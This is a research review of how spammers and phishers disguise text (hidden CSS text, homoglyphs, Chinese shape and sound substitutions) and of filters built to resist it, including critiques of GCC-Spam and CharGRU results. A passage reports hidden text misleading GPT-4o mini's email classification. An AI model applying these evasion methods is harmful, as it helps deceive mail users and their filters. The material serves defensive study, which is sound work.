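Most emails are written in HTML, the language of web pages, with style rules called CSS that set the size, colour and position of the text. A sender can use these rules to add text that the recipient will not see. Cisco Talos' *Seasoning email threats with hidden text salting*, published in January 2025 by the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes this as "hidden text salting". Suppose the email contains this code:

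`pass<span style="font-size:0">xk</span>word`

A sender can hide letters inside a word by setting their font size to zero. If the "xk" in "passxkword" is hidden this way, the reader sees "password", but a filter that only removes the HTML tags gets "passxkword". A character-level model helps only a little, because its input still includes the hidden letters. It can match "pass" and "word", but the sender can put hidden letters between all eight letters of "password".

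Cisco Talos monitored the technique from March 2024 to July 2025 and gives examples in *Too salty to handle*. A phishing email that impersonated the bank Wells Fargo had random hidden characters inside its keywords. Another put zero-width characters between the letters of "Norton LifeLock", a security brand. Senders also hid whole sentences, such as "Great news, we've got your order" in tiny type in a fake PayPal message. This is the same kind of padding with innocent text that Wittel and Wu tested in 2004, except that the reader can't see it. Hidden French words in an English email that impersonated the retailer Harbor Freight confused Microsoft's language detection. Such confusion could send a message to the wrong filtering rules.

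Hidden text can also mislead large language models. Talos gave GPT-4o mini the full HTML of a phishing email that asked recipients to keep their Outlook password. The model correctly described the email as "Request Action", but it answered "Schedule Meeting" after Talos added a little hidden text. This was a single hand-made demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work.

Hidden text doesn't prove that an email is phishing. Shops hide preview text and tracking images, and many legitimate emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers and hide one of them. Talos searched about a month of emails that customers had reclassified and found rules that hide content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. But customers reclassify an email when they disagree with the filter, so the sample isn't typical of all mail. Talos recommends removing invisible text before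 any other part of the filter processes the message, which also protects language models.

### Cleaning the characters or reading the picture

Unicode's standard normalisation rules replace some characters with simpler equivalents. One version, NFKC, turns the mathematical "9" from the spam password mentioned earlier into an ordinary 9. It does not change a Cyrillic "а", which is a real letter in another alphabet, or remove zero-width spaces. A filter therefore needs several cleaning steps, each of which can damage legitimate text.

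| Disguise | Step that reverses it | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Styled letters and digits | NFKC normalisation | Loses the styling, which is seldom important |
| Accents on English letters | Separate the accents and delete them | "Résumé" becomes "resume" |
| Letters from another alphabet | Unicode's list of confusable characters | Garbles real Russian or Greek |
| Zero-width characters | Delete them | Changes some Persian words and splits some emojis |
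| Text hidden by CSS | Remove the hidden parts of the HTML | May remove a layout meant for phones |

These steps take little computation and need no training data. Their main weakness is the list of look-alikes. Boucher and colleagues call building a complete one a daunting task, and a list that gives each symbol only one meaning can't handle an "α" that means "a" in one word and "d" in the next. Still, in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, replacing every unusual character with the plain letter most similar in appearance almost completely undid the accents. On more varied look-alikes, combining adversarial training with character vectors made from pictures worked better for most tasks, but the simple rule did better on toxic comments.

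A filter can avoid relying on a list of look-alike and invisible characters by rendering the message as a person would see it, then using character recognition to turn the image back into text. Boucher and colleagues tried this on their attacks against machine translation. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used homoglyphs. Recognition errors lowered translation quality on ordinary text by 6.2%. The same approach should also work on text hidden by CSS, and it could read words that the sender has put in an image.

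Character recognition did much worse on the extortion emails, restoring only 65.3% of the words. The extortionists used accents and Greek letters that a reader can see are wrong, whereas Boucher and colleagues used look-alikes nearly identical to the original letters. Lee and colleagues' program also had to identify each of these characters on its own, while Boucher and colleagues' program recognised whole sentences. Character recognition therefore works best when the disguise is hardest for a person to notice.

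Attackers can also mislead systems that read text as images, including character recognition and some neural networks. *When Vision Fails* (2023) describes attacks that do this with combining marks, which are accents and similar signs that Unicode can attach to any letter. The marks change the displayed text only slightly.

Image-based reading has a narrower use in checking domain names, the part of a web address that identifies the site. Scammers imitated PayPal's domain name as early as July 2000 by writing the final "l" as a capital "I". In *GlyphNet*, Gupta, Tomar and Garg (2023) trained a convolutional network on pictures of domain names, half of them real and half altered by a program that replaced one or two characters. The network needs only the name being checked, whereas earlier systems compared it with the real name it imitated, which a filter may not know. It classified 93% of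 400,000 test pictures correctly, while three earlier designs scored between 71% and 83% on the same data.

That accuracy is too low for a filter to block links on this evidence alone. If one domain name in a thousand is fake, a system that mislabels 7% of the real ones raises about 70 false alarms for every fake it catches. The same program also generated both the training and test fakes, so the network may have learned patterns specific to that program.

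Images are also a poor way to catch the best imitations. In Arial, the font that Gupta and colleagues used, the Latin and Cyrillic "a" look the same, so a network given only the image cannot tell them apart. Their code points differ, so a program can immediately detect the mixture of alphabets. Many browsers already use this information, as Boucher and colleagues note, and display "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters as "xn--pypl-53dc".

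## Chinese spam, where one character replaces another by shape or sound

An altered English word usually keeps most of its letters, so a character-level model can still match part of it. But many Chinese words have only one or two characters, so a single substitution can remove half the word or all of it. *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) quotes a scam text message offering a "red packet" (红包), a gift of money, in which the sender replaced 红 ("red") with 江 ("river"). A Chinese reader can still guess the intended word, because the two characters have the same right half and "river packet" makes no sense.

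Other substitutes sound like the original. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the character for "hang" replaces the one for "melon".

| Original | Substitute | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 红 (hóng, "red") | 江 (jiāng, "river") | Shape: the right half |
| 瓜 (guā, "melon") | 挂 (guà, "hang") | Sound: the syllable, but not the tone |
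| 微 (wēi, "tiny") | 薇 (wēi, a fern) | Shape and sound |

When spam replaces the Chinese character for "red" with the one for "river", a filter can't simply change it back, because "river" also appears in many legitimate messages. A Cyrillic letter in an English word is easier to spot because it belongs to a different alphabet. There are also far more possible substitutions in Chinese than in English. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of Chinese characters at more than 50,000, and Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 297 possible substitutes per character in their data. The lack of spaces between Chinese words also makes it harder for a spelling corrector to find the word that contains the wrong character.

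A model's input doesn't encode which characters look or sound alike. In UTF-8, 红 ("red") is E7 BA A2 and 江 ("river") is E6 B1 9F, with no byte in common. RETVec's binary codes for them differ in nine of 24 bits, compared with four for the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Training on ordinary text doesn't supply the missing information, because it gives similar vectors to characters used in similar contexts. Jiang and colleagues found that such vectors place 惊 ("shock") near 愕 ("startled"), but not near 景 ("view"), which shares a component and a syllable with it. Sculley and colleagues suggested that a short run of characters carries more information in Chinese. If so, each substitution also removes more information.

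Writing the text in pinyin, the standard romanisation, would undo many substitutions by sound. But pinyin can't connect characters that look alike but sound different, such as "hong" and "jiang", and it gives some unrelated words the same spelling. Without tone marks, "to hit someone" and "adult" are both "da ren".

### GCC-Spam's table of similar characters

*GCC-Spam* (Wang, Xu and Pan, 2025) gets this missing information from a table of character similarities. It takes the table and the basic classifier from *Adversarial Spam Detector With Character Similarity Network* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

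Each Chinese character has two short codes. The seven-part shape code records the layout (such as left-right or top-bottom), the character's "four-corner" dictionary code and the number of strokes. The four-part sound code covers the initial consonant, the rest of the syllable and the tone. Comparing two characters' codes gives a shape score and a sound score, each between 0 and 1, and the program keeps the higher one:

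$$\text{sim}(c_i,c_j)=\max\big(\text{sim}_g(c_i,c_j),\ \text{sim}_p(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

Here *g* stands for glyph, or shape, and *p* for pronunciation. Taking the maximum of the two scores makes sense because a spammer needs a substitute that matches in only one of these ways. The characters for "melon" and "hang" look different, so an average would understate how alike they sound.

The scores then determine each character's vector. The program finds *N(cᵢ)*, the set of characters whose similarity to *cᵢ* exceeds a threshold, and averages their ordinary context-based vectors (w2v), giving common characters more weight:

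$$\text{emb}(c_i)=\frac{\sum_{c_k\in N(c_i)}\text{freq}(c_k)\,\text{w2v}(c_k)}{\sum_{c_k\in N(c_i)}\text{freq}(c_k)}$$

Suppose the characters for "tiny" and "fern" resemble each other but no other character, and that "tiny" makes up 30 of every 10,000 characters and "fern" makes up one. Both get the same vector, which is 97% "tiny" and 3% "fern". The rare substitute therefore takes on the meaning of the common original, even if the substitute never appeared in the classifier's training data.

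This loses some of the distinction between characters, as robust encodings did. "River" moves towards "red" in legitimate messages too, and when both characters are common, the average blurs them. A self-attention layer, which weighs each character against the others in the message, may recover some of the difference from context. The classifier uses the average of that layer's outputs.

### Contrastive learning and generated spam

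Wang and colleagues added two things to the earlier design. The first, contrastive learning, trains the network to give similar vectors to messages with the same label. For a batch of *N* messages with vectors *z*, where *P(i)* is the set of other messages with the same label as message *i*, the added loss is:

$$L_{CL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a}e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_a)/\tau}}$$

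In this formula, "sim" is the cosine similarity of two message vectors, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls when a spam message's vector moves closer to those of other spam and further from those of legitimate messages. RETVec's training used a related loss to bring together different spellings of one word. GCC-Spam's loss compares whole messages by label, so the model learns about substitutions only indirectly.

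The second addition is a generator that rewrites spam to get it past the classifier. A network based on BERT selects which characters to replace and what to replace them with. The generator's reward is 1 − *D*, where *D* is the spam probability the classifier assigns to the rewritten message. A penalty discourages substitutes that don't resemble the original. The classifier trains on the rewritten spam, a form of adversarial training in which the generator and classifier improve together.

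However, the penalty uses the same similarity table as the classifier. The generator therefore mostly produces substitutions that the character vectors already account for, and its training does little to encourage ones that the table misses. Wang and colleagues mention spammers who write "Vx" for WeChat because it sounds similar. Their table, as they describe it, covers only Chinese characters, so it wouldn't link those letters to the Chinese name.

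### What the scores can and can't show

Wang and colleagues tested four versions on Chinese spam that contained altered characters and reworded messages. The baseline is the 2023 design. The two "augmented" versions add training messages written by a large language model. In the static version, the language model writes all of these messages before training starts. In the dynamic version, it writes new ones after each pass through the data, imitating messages that the classifier got wrong.

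| Version | Test messages | Accuracy (%) | Spam caught (%) | Legitimate messages flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8,004 | 94.0 | 97 | 13 |
| Static augmentation | 52,935 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 14.6 |
| Dynamic augmentation | 16,007 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 3.0 |
| GCC-Spam | 16,007 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 3.6 |

GCC-Spam's main improvement over the baseline is in false alarms, which fell from 13% to 3.6% of legitimate messages. That is still too many for a filter that deletes mail. Its lead over dynamic augmentation is only about 50 messages out of 16,007, and it flagged slightly more legitimate mail than dynamic augmentation did. The test sets also differ in size, and the static version's test set had a larger share of legitimate messages, so that version's poor score may be partly due to the different test set.

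Wang and colleagues promise ablation studies, which remove one part of a system at a time, but they report no separate results for the generator or for contrastive learning. The baseline already includes the similarity table, so the scores don't show how much the table helps. They also report no test on substitutions missing from the table, which would show whether the system can handle unanticipated ones.

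### Two earlier designs

Jiang and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, tested their 2019 system StoneSkipping more strictly in one respect. They trained classifiers on about 49,000 text messages in their original spelling and put the altered characters only in the test set.

StoneSkipping represents similarities between characters as a graph of 25,949 characters joined by 7.7 million links. The links are based on pinyin, stroke order, and Zhengma, a system for typing characters by their components. StoneSkipping takes ten random walks of 80 steps from each character and gives similar vectors to characters that appear near each other on the walks, so it can relate two characters that have no direct link. It also sorts characters into 500 overlapping families to identify common patterns of substitution.

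A gate then mixes each character's graph vector *G* with its context-based vector *T*:

$$N=P\odot T+(1-P)\odot G$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry. The network learns the weights *P* for each character, so it can rely on meaning for some characters and on similarity for others. GCC-Spam cannot do this, because its averaging replaces the original vector. A bidirectional LSTM then adds information from the rest of the message.

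| Character vectors or method | Text messages, accuracy (%) | Product reviews, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | 80.7 | 69.3 |
| Spelling corrector | 78.2 | 68.8 |
| StoneSkipping's graph only | 83.9 | 81.2 |
| Complete StoneSkipping | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The graph alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain over context vectors on both collections. This is stronger evidence for the value of similarity data than anything in the GCC-Spam results. But although the substitutes were new to the classifier, the graph covers so many characters that it probably contained nearly all of them. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when substitutes are missing from the similarity data.

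TextShield (Li and colleagues, 2020) learns some of the similarity between characters. It gives each character three vectors, for meaning, shape and sound. A small convolutional network produces the shape vector from a 24-by-24-pixel picture of the character, so it needs no table of look-alikes. The characters for "tiny" and the fern have the same sound vector because they have the same pinyin spelling.

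Before any of this, a translation network tries to restore the original text. It works like a program that translates between languages, except that it translates disguised Chinese into plain Chinese. The researchers trained it on two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task. They then collected disguised abusive and pornographic posts that people had written on social media, and measured how many a convolutional classifier caught. These are the results for posts with up to three alterations:

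| Defence | Abusive posts caught (%) | Pornographic posts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Spelling corrector | 50.6 | 46.8 |
| Three vectors | 76.0 | 73.2 |
| Translation | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Three vectors and translation | 91.9 | 90.8 |

Translation helped more than the vectors, although it corrected fewer than 20% of substitutions by sound in abusive posts and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. It corrected over 60% of inserted characters. Li and colleagues argue that the classifier can still succeed even if translation repairs only one or two disguised words. Inserting characters and writing words in pinyin were the two most common tricks in these posts, ahead of substituting similar characters.

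Li and colleagues also adapted the TextBugger attack to Chinese and let it query the complete system. With both defences, the attack's success rate against abuse detection fell from 86.0% to 21.9%, while four commercial services failed 87% to 94% of the time. But the attack used the same six kinds of alteration as the translator's training pairs, so the posts written by people are a more convincing test. They did not test spam and left spam email for future work.

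### Likeness learned from text

A large language model may learn which characters people exchange without a similarity table, if its training text contains enough examples. Yang and colleagues tested this on nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. With instructions in Chinese, the models caught an average of 86% of toxic sentences in their original form, 69% with similar-looking characters and 51% with similar-sounding ones. Traditional characters didn't reduce detection, with 90% of those sentences caught. The traditional and simplified forms of "happy" (樂 and 乐) look less alike than "red" and "river", but much Chinese text exists in both systems, which probably explains why the models could connect them.

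A few examples can make a model flag more text, but they aren't enough to teach it to connect altered characters with the originals. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on ten altered sentences, it caught 98% of sentences with characters split into their parts, up from 59%, but it also flagged 30.6% of harmless sentences, up from 2.7%. Chinese speakers who checked its explanations judged that it had misinterpreted 74% of the split text.

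Newer models still have trouble with altered shapes. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hateful, abusive and harmless text. They split characters such as 加 ("add") into 力口, or imitated the parts with the Japanese letters カロ. Two people identified 99% of the altered characters without context. The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text. Their overall accuracy fell by just five points because the alterations also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Warning the models about disguised characters raised the share of correct decisions they kept by at most 1.5 points.

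*ReCAST* has the most recent comparison on real spam. It used 1,000 Chinese text messages, about three quarters of them fraud, gambling or pornography. A language model with nine billion weights, trained only on messages and their labels, was 75.8% accurate. RoCBert, which uses the meaning, sound and shape of characters, reached 79.1% with roughly a ninetieth as many weights. Training the larger model on more disguised examples raised its accuracy to 80.6%. It reached 86.6% when it was also trained to find the disguised parts, name the type of disguise and restore the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 92.2% without special training, but with 1.6 trillion weights it is too slow and expensive to check every message. None of the legitimate messages contained deliberate disguises, so the models could also treat a disguise as evidence of spam, as Graham's filter did with "V1agra".

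## Three small character-level networks tested on phishing email

In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) wanted a phishing detector light enough to work as a browser extension. They trained three character-level networks on about 228,000 emails, using ordinary processors, and tested them on phishing messages before and after altering the text. One is a convolutional network (CNN) of the kind introduced in 2015, and the other two, CharGRU and CharBiLSTM, are recurrent networks. The best of the three has only 49,700 weights.

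### Reading one character at a time

A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each character, it updates this memory using the character's vector. After the last character, a final layer converts the memory into a probability that the email is phishing.

In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), learned gates control how much of the memory changes at each step. For one number in the memory, the rule is:

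$$h_t=(1-z_t)\,h_{t-1}+z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old value, *h̃*ₜ is the proposed new value, and *z*ₜ is the gate, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the word "password" sets a value to 1 and the proposed value is 0 at every later character. After 100 characters, only 0.003% of the original value is left if the gate stays at 0.1, compared with 37% if it stays at 0.01. To connect the beginning of an email with the end, the network has to learn to keep its gates close to 0 through text that doesn't matter.

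This could help with "v.i.a.g.r.a", which the hand-made CNN detector missed. A GRU can in principle learn to close its gates at each dot and then continue with the word, if the training messages include enough spellings like this.

An LSTM works similarly but has three gates instead of two and a separate memory. CharBiLSTM uses two LSTMs, one reading forwards and one backwards, which takes more computing. In Chiper and Ionescu's first version, each pass through the training data took over seven hours, so the planned 30 passes would have taken about nine days. They chose network sizes that kept each pass to around 45 minutes. The comparison therefore shows which design did best with limited computing, and a larger CharBiLSTM might have beaten CharGRU.

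All three networks have an alphabet of 95 characters and read at most 1,500 characters of an email. Their input evidently includes the HTML code, because the code influenced some of their decisions. Code and hidden text can therefore use up much of the 1,500 characters before the visible message begins.

### Two sets of figures that disagree

Chiper and Ionescu attacked the networks by altering 10% of the characters in phishing emails, using DeepWordBug's kinds of misspelling. They then trained new copies of the networks on data in which 40% of the phishing emails had been altered, and tested those copies on altered phishing emails too. They never altered the legitimate emails.

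| Network | Measure | Unaltered test (%) | Altered test (%) | Altered test after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharGRU | Accuracy | 97.7 | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| CharGRU | Weighted recall | 97.7 | 95.6 | 98.5 |
| CharBiLSTM | Accuracy | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| CharBiLSTM | Weighted recall | 96.6 | 95.7 | 97.5 |
| CNN | Accuracy | 93.7 | 91.3 | 95.2 |
| CNN | Weighted recall | 75.8 | 77.2 | 89.5 |

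CharGRU did best in the first and last columns, but the two recurrent networks were practically tied on altered mail without adversarial training. There, CharGRU was ahead by 0.04 points in accuracy and behind by 0.13 in weighted recall. Chiper and Ionescu nevertheless conclude that CharGRU did best in every test.

The CNN's results have a more serious problem, because weighted recall should equal accuracy. Weighted recall is the share of each class that the network labels correctly, averaged according to the size of the class. If class *c* has *n*꜀ emails, of which the network labels *t*꜀ correctly, and there are *N* emails in all, then:

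$$\text{weighted recall}=\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{t_c}{n_c}=\frac{\sum_c t_c}{N}=\text{accuracy}$$

The two figures match for the recurrent networks on unaltered mail and are close in their other tests, but for the CNN they differ by 18 points on unaltered mail. The CNN's published precision, recall and F1 for that test are consistent with one another and with an accuracy of 75.8%. They fit a network that labelled almost every email in one class correctly but only about half of those in the other. The 93.7% is therefore probably the mistake, or comes from a different run.

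The discrepancy affects both the size of the CNN's deficit and whether altering the phishing emails appears to have hurt its performance. The CNN's accuracy fell on the altered emails, but its weighted recall rose slightly. It comes last on either measure, so its ranking is more reliable than its exact scores.

Chiper and Ionescu attribute the CNN's weakness to its fixed windows, which make it hard to connect distant parts of an email. A recurrent network can carry information through the whole text, and they think this helps it cope with small alterations. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by widening the windows. It also doesn't obviously explain why the CNN was almost always right about one class and wrong about half of the other. A badly placed threshold between "phishing" and "legitimate" could produce that pattern, and it could be moved without retraining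 the network. Chiper and Ionescu take the low recall to mean that the CNN missed more phishing, and if phishing was the weaker class, it missed about half.

### Which characters drove a decision

To find out what the networks relied on, Chiper and Ionescu adapted Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image classifiers. A layer inside the network produces several features, each with a value at every position in the text. Grad-CAM first measures how strongly the phishing score *y* depends on feature *k*, by averaging its gradient over all *T* positions. It then adds up the features at each position, using those averages as weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

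$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_t^k},\qquad L_t=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A_t^k\Big)$$

Suppose one feature responds to capital letters and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to ordinary office words and has a weight of −0.2. At a position in "CLICK", where the features have values of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.43 and the character gets a strong colour. At a position in "meeting", with values of 0.1 and 0.8, the sum is −0.11, so the character stays uncoloured.

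In correctly detected emails, the strongest colours fell on links, HTML tags, capitalised words such as "CLICK HERE" and manipulative wording. One of the published maps shows a legitimate email from 2007 or later that the network labelled phishing. The email contained changes to a computer program, and Chiper and Ionescu attribute the error to its many symbols, capitalised terms and irregular patterns, which look like phishing. Such a filter might also mislabel other legitimate emails that contain code.

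A heat map can reveal a bad clue like this one, but a few examples can't show how often the network relies on it. A strong colour on a link also doesn't prove that the network would change its classification without the link. Deleting the coloured characters and running the network again would test that.

### Were the edits aimed at the network?

The 10% rate is the share of characters changed. It doesn't show whether DeepWordBug's search chose those characters, and the results look more like those of random edits.

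An email that fills the 1,500-character limit would have about 150 altered characters, yet CharGRU lost only 1.7 points of accuracy. That figure understates the effect on phishing detection because the legitimate half of the test set was unaltered. The published averages imply that the two classes were nearly equal in size, so the share of phishing that CharGRU caught must have fallen by between three and four points. The 2015 character network lost much more on Enron mail, about 20 points, under DeepWordBug's chosen edits.

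A real DeepWordBug search also did far more harm to the word-based detectors of Kulal and colleagues, which caught 84% to 92% of the phishing emails before the attack and 2% to 66% after it. But word-based detectors are easier targets, and these emails averaged only 31 words, so 30 edits could damage most of the text. The contrast with CharGRU therefore reflects differences in the model, the length of the email and probably the attack.

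CharGRU's 96.0% is good evidence that it tolerates a lot of noise, but weak evidence of how it would handle a sender who tests messages against the detector and keeps the ones that pass. A search like the one Pruthi and colleagues ran, in which the attacker tries every permitted edit, would test that much better, and it can be run quickly against a network that takes nine milliseconds per email.

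### When only the phishing contains errors

After adversarial training, CharGRU had an error rate of 1.4% on altered mail, lower than the original network's 2.3% on unaltered mail. Chiper and Ionescu take this as a sign of how valuable adversarial training is. But altering a text removes information, so a network that only learned to handle the misspellings should at best match its original score.

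A simpler explanation is that the networks used the misspellings themselves to identify phishing. In the training data, heavy character noise occurred only in phishing emails. In the altered test, the phishing emails had this noise and the legitimate ones did not. A network could do very well by learning to label badly garbled text as phishing, without recognising any disguised words. A spelling checker that counted errors could use the same clue.

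This is partly realistic, since banks and coworkers don't write "acc0unt", and Graham relied on that when he treated misspellings as evidence of spam. But the test can't separate two skills that a filter needs. When a sender alters one or two important words, the filter has to recognise "password" in "pas5word". Noticing that a tenth of the characters are wrong helps only when the sender alters the whole message, and a sender who discovers this can alter less.

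A network that treats garbled text as a sign of phishing may also flag legitimate mail. The network that flagged the program code was reacting to symbols and irregular text, and training on garbled phishing would probably strengthen that reaction. It could also lead the network to flag legitimate messages that contain part numbers or chemical names, or that are in a language rare in its training data.

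Two further tests would settle most of this. The first would alter the legitimate emails at the same rate as the phishing, as Bratko and colleagues did with their compression filters in 2006, so that noise no longer indicates one class. The second would run the adversarially retrained networks on unaltered phishing, because the published results cover them only on altered mail, whereas the original networks were tested on both. Since 60% of the phishing in their training data was unaltered, the retrained networks may well have kept most of their ability to recognise it, but the size of any loss is unknown.

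### Old spam with a new label

Many of the emails labelled "phishing" are not phishing in the usual sense. Chiper and Ionescu's sources include Nazario's collection of phishing emails and a set of Nigerian fraud letters, but also general spam collections such as TREC, CEAS 2008, Ling-Spam and SpamAssassin. The University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus* describes 52,790 messages labelled as spam and 39,399 as legitimate, with no separate label for phishing. One email that Chiper and Ionescu present in a heat map as correctly detected phishing is an advertisement that begins "Do You Want To Teach and Grow Rich?" and asks the reader to phone a number.

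Counting spam as phishing is common. Rabbi, Champa and Zibran list all 481 spams in Ling-Spam and all 50,199 in TREC 2007 as phishing. The *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) gives the usual justification, that phishing is a type of spam and is likewise unwanted and deceptive. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) leaves out general spam collections as unsuitable. That choice makes more sense for a phishing detector, because an advertisement for pills is easy to identify by what it sells, while a good phishing email copies a message that a real bank might send. Mixing the two matters less when testing whether character-level models cope with altered spelling, because spammers and phishers use the same tricks.

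A detector's accuracy can depend on the age of the emails it was trained on. Kulal and colleagues trained their detectors on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on phishing from later years. Their best detector's F1 score on unaltered emails was 99.2% for the training period and 86.6% for the later years. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) notes that most widely used email collections date from before 2010. It also cites an experiment by Pajola and colleagues in which classical detectors trained on old collections lost up to 40 points of accuracy on emails written by a language model. Such emails usually contain no spelling mistakes, so a detector that relied on mistakes would have little evidence to use.

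Combining collections is also a problem when the phishing and legitimate mail come from different sources. With Ling-Spam, a network can succeed by learning what linguists write about. Enron-Spam takes its legitimate messages from the Enron collection, according to ACL Wiki's *Spam filtering datasets*, and that company's name and staff appear throughout. A detector that relies on these clues scores high on unaltered mail and loses little when someone misspells words in the phishing, because the clues in the legitimate mail are unchanged.

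The training and test data may also overlap. The split sizes that Chiper and Ionescu give add up to more emails than the whole corpus contains. This could be a counting error, or some emails could be in more than one split, in which case the networks would have been tested partly on emails used to train them. According to the *MeAJOR Corpus*, some newer collections are samples from older ones, so a researcher who merges several can include the same email twice without noticing.

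### A trained detector against a prompted one

Chiper and Ionescu also compared the adversarially trained CharGRU with Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta with 3.2 billion weights, on 1,000 emails from the altered test. Both models ran on a laptop processor with no graphics card.

| | CharGRU | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 76.8% |
| Time per email | 0.009 seconds | 7.56 seconds |
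| Weights | 49,700 | 3.2 billion |

CharGRU was about 800 times faster, which is what matters most for a browser extension. Nobody wants to wait seven seconds for each email, however accurate the answer. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because CharGRU had trained on emails from the same collections, with the same kind of misspelling, while Llama received only a prompt. (Chiper and Ionescu call this both "in-context learning", which normally means that the prompt contains examples, and "zero-shot", which means that it doesn't.)

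The published averages imply that Llama was right about 96% of one class and 64% of the other, but they don't show which was which. Llama either caught nearly all the phishing but flagged about a third of the legitimate mail, or flagged little legitimate mail but missed about a third of the phishing. CharGRU was about equally good at both classes. Its 94.9% is surprisingly low, since the same network scored 98.6% on the full altered test. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample of 1,000, so these emails must have differed from the rest.

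*Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (Lin, Liu and Fan, 2025) tested the same size of Llama 3.2 on two of the collections that Chiper and Ionescu used. With only a prompt, Llama was 58.7% accurate on SpamAssassin and 67.1% on CEAS 2008. Training it on 1,000 emails and their labels did not help. When each training email also came with a short explanation of its label, written by GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose to 96.3% and 89.1%. These emails were not altered, so the scores are not directly comparable with CharGRU's, but they suggest that much of CharGRU's 18-point lead over Llama came from training rather than from reading characters.

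Lin and colleagues also found that two conventional classifiers trained on CEAS 2008 were at least 98.9% accurate on that collection, but at most 84% accurate on three others. The trained Llama stayed above 85% on all four. A small detector trained on one set of collections, such as CharGRU, might lose accuracy on new mail as the conventional classifiers did. Training CharGRU on some of Chiper and Ionescu's sources and testing it on the others would show whether it does.

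### Characters outside the 95

The misspellings in these tests were swaps, substitutions, deletions and insertions within words. They did not include homoglyphs, invisible characters or emojis, and a 95-character alphabet can represent very few of these. The recurrent networks therefore have the same limitation as the 2015 network, and their memory doesn't help because the information is lost before the text reaches them.

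A longer alphabet is an easy improvement for a model this small. In *Real-time browser-integrated phishing uniform resource locator detection via deep learning*, Dam, Han and colleagues also built a browser extension around a GRU, but theirs reads web addresses in both directions. They enlarged its alphabet to 366 characters to catch disguised links. If each character has a vector of 64 numbers, the 271 additional characters would add about 17,000 weights to a network like CharGRU. This would make the network a third larger, but it would still be tiny compared with any language model. The training emails would also have to contain the added characters.

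Collections of ordinary email may not contain enough of these characters for training or testing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) looked for homoglyphs in its test emails and found five messages with unusual characters, all left over from old email software. GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok-3 classified those messages correctly in 42 of 45 attempts, but none of the five contained a deliberate disguise.

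## Token-based filters trained or repaired to withstand altered text

CharGRU got its best score on misspelled phishing after training on misspelled phishing. A filter that reads words or word pieces can also train on misspellings, or a program can correct each message's spelling before the filter reads it. If either method works well enough, an existing filter doesn't need to switch to character input.

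### Six filters without a defence

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested token-based filters that had not been prepared for altered text. They trained six filters on mail from Enron, SpamAssassin and TREC 2007. Five read whole words: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer, a convolutional network, a fully connected ("dense") network, and a small transformer. The sixth, DistilBERT, is a smaller version of BERT that reads word pieces.

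To find the words worth attacking, the researchers gave the LSTM each word on its own and recorded the spam probability. This took less than a minute, while DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score took hours. Their program then altered the most spam-like words in spam and the most innocent words in legitimate mail, changing 30% of the letters in each. With inserted letters, "localhost" became "loscahblhost". Another version of the attack replaced the chosen words with the unknown token. These are the results on Enron mail, where the attack covered 3% of the words:

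| Filter | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, unknown tokens (%) | Accuracy, letters inserted (%) | Legitimate mail flagged, letters inserted (%) | Spam missed, letters inserted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 55.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 0.1 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 41.7 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional | 98.9 | 88.8 | 77.1 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 81.1 | 79.4 | 42.8 | 0.1 |
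| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 28.2 | 1.9 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 55.4 | 63.7 | 73.3 | 2.0 |

Inserting letters lowered every filter's score more than swapping, deleting or replacing them did. Substituting synonyms had little effect, lowering no filter's score by more than 4.5 points under any of the three methods of choosing which words to replace.

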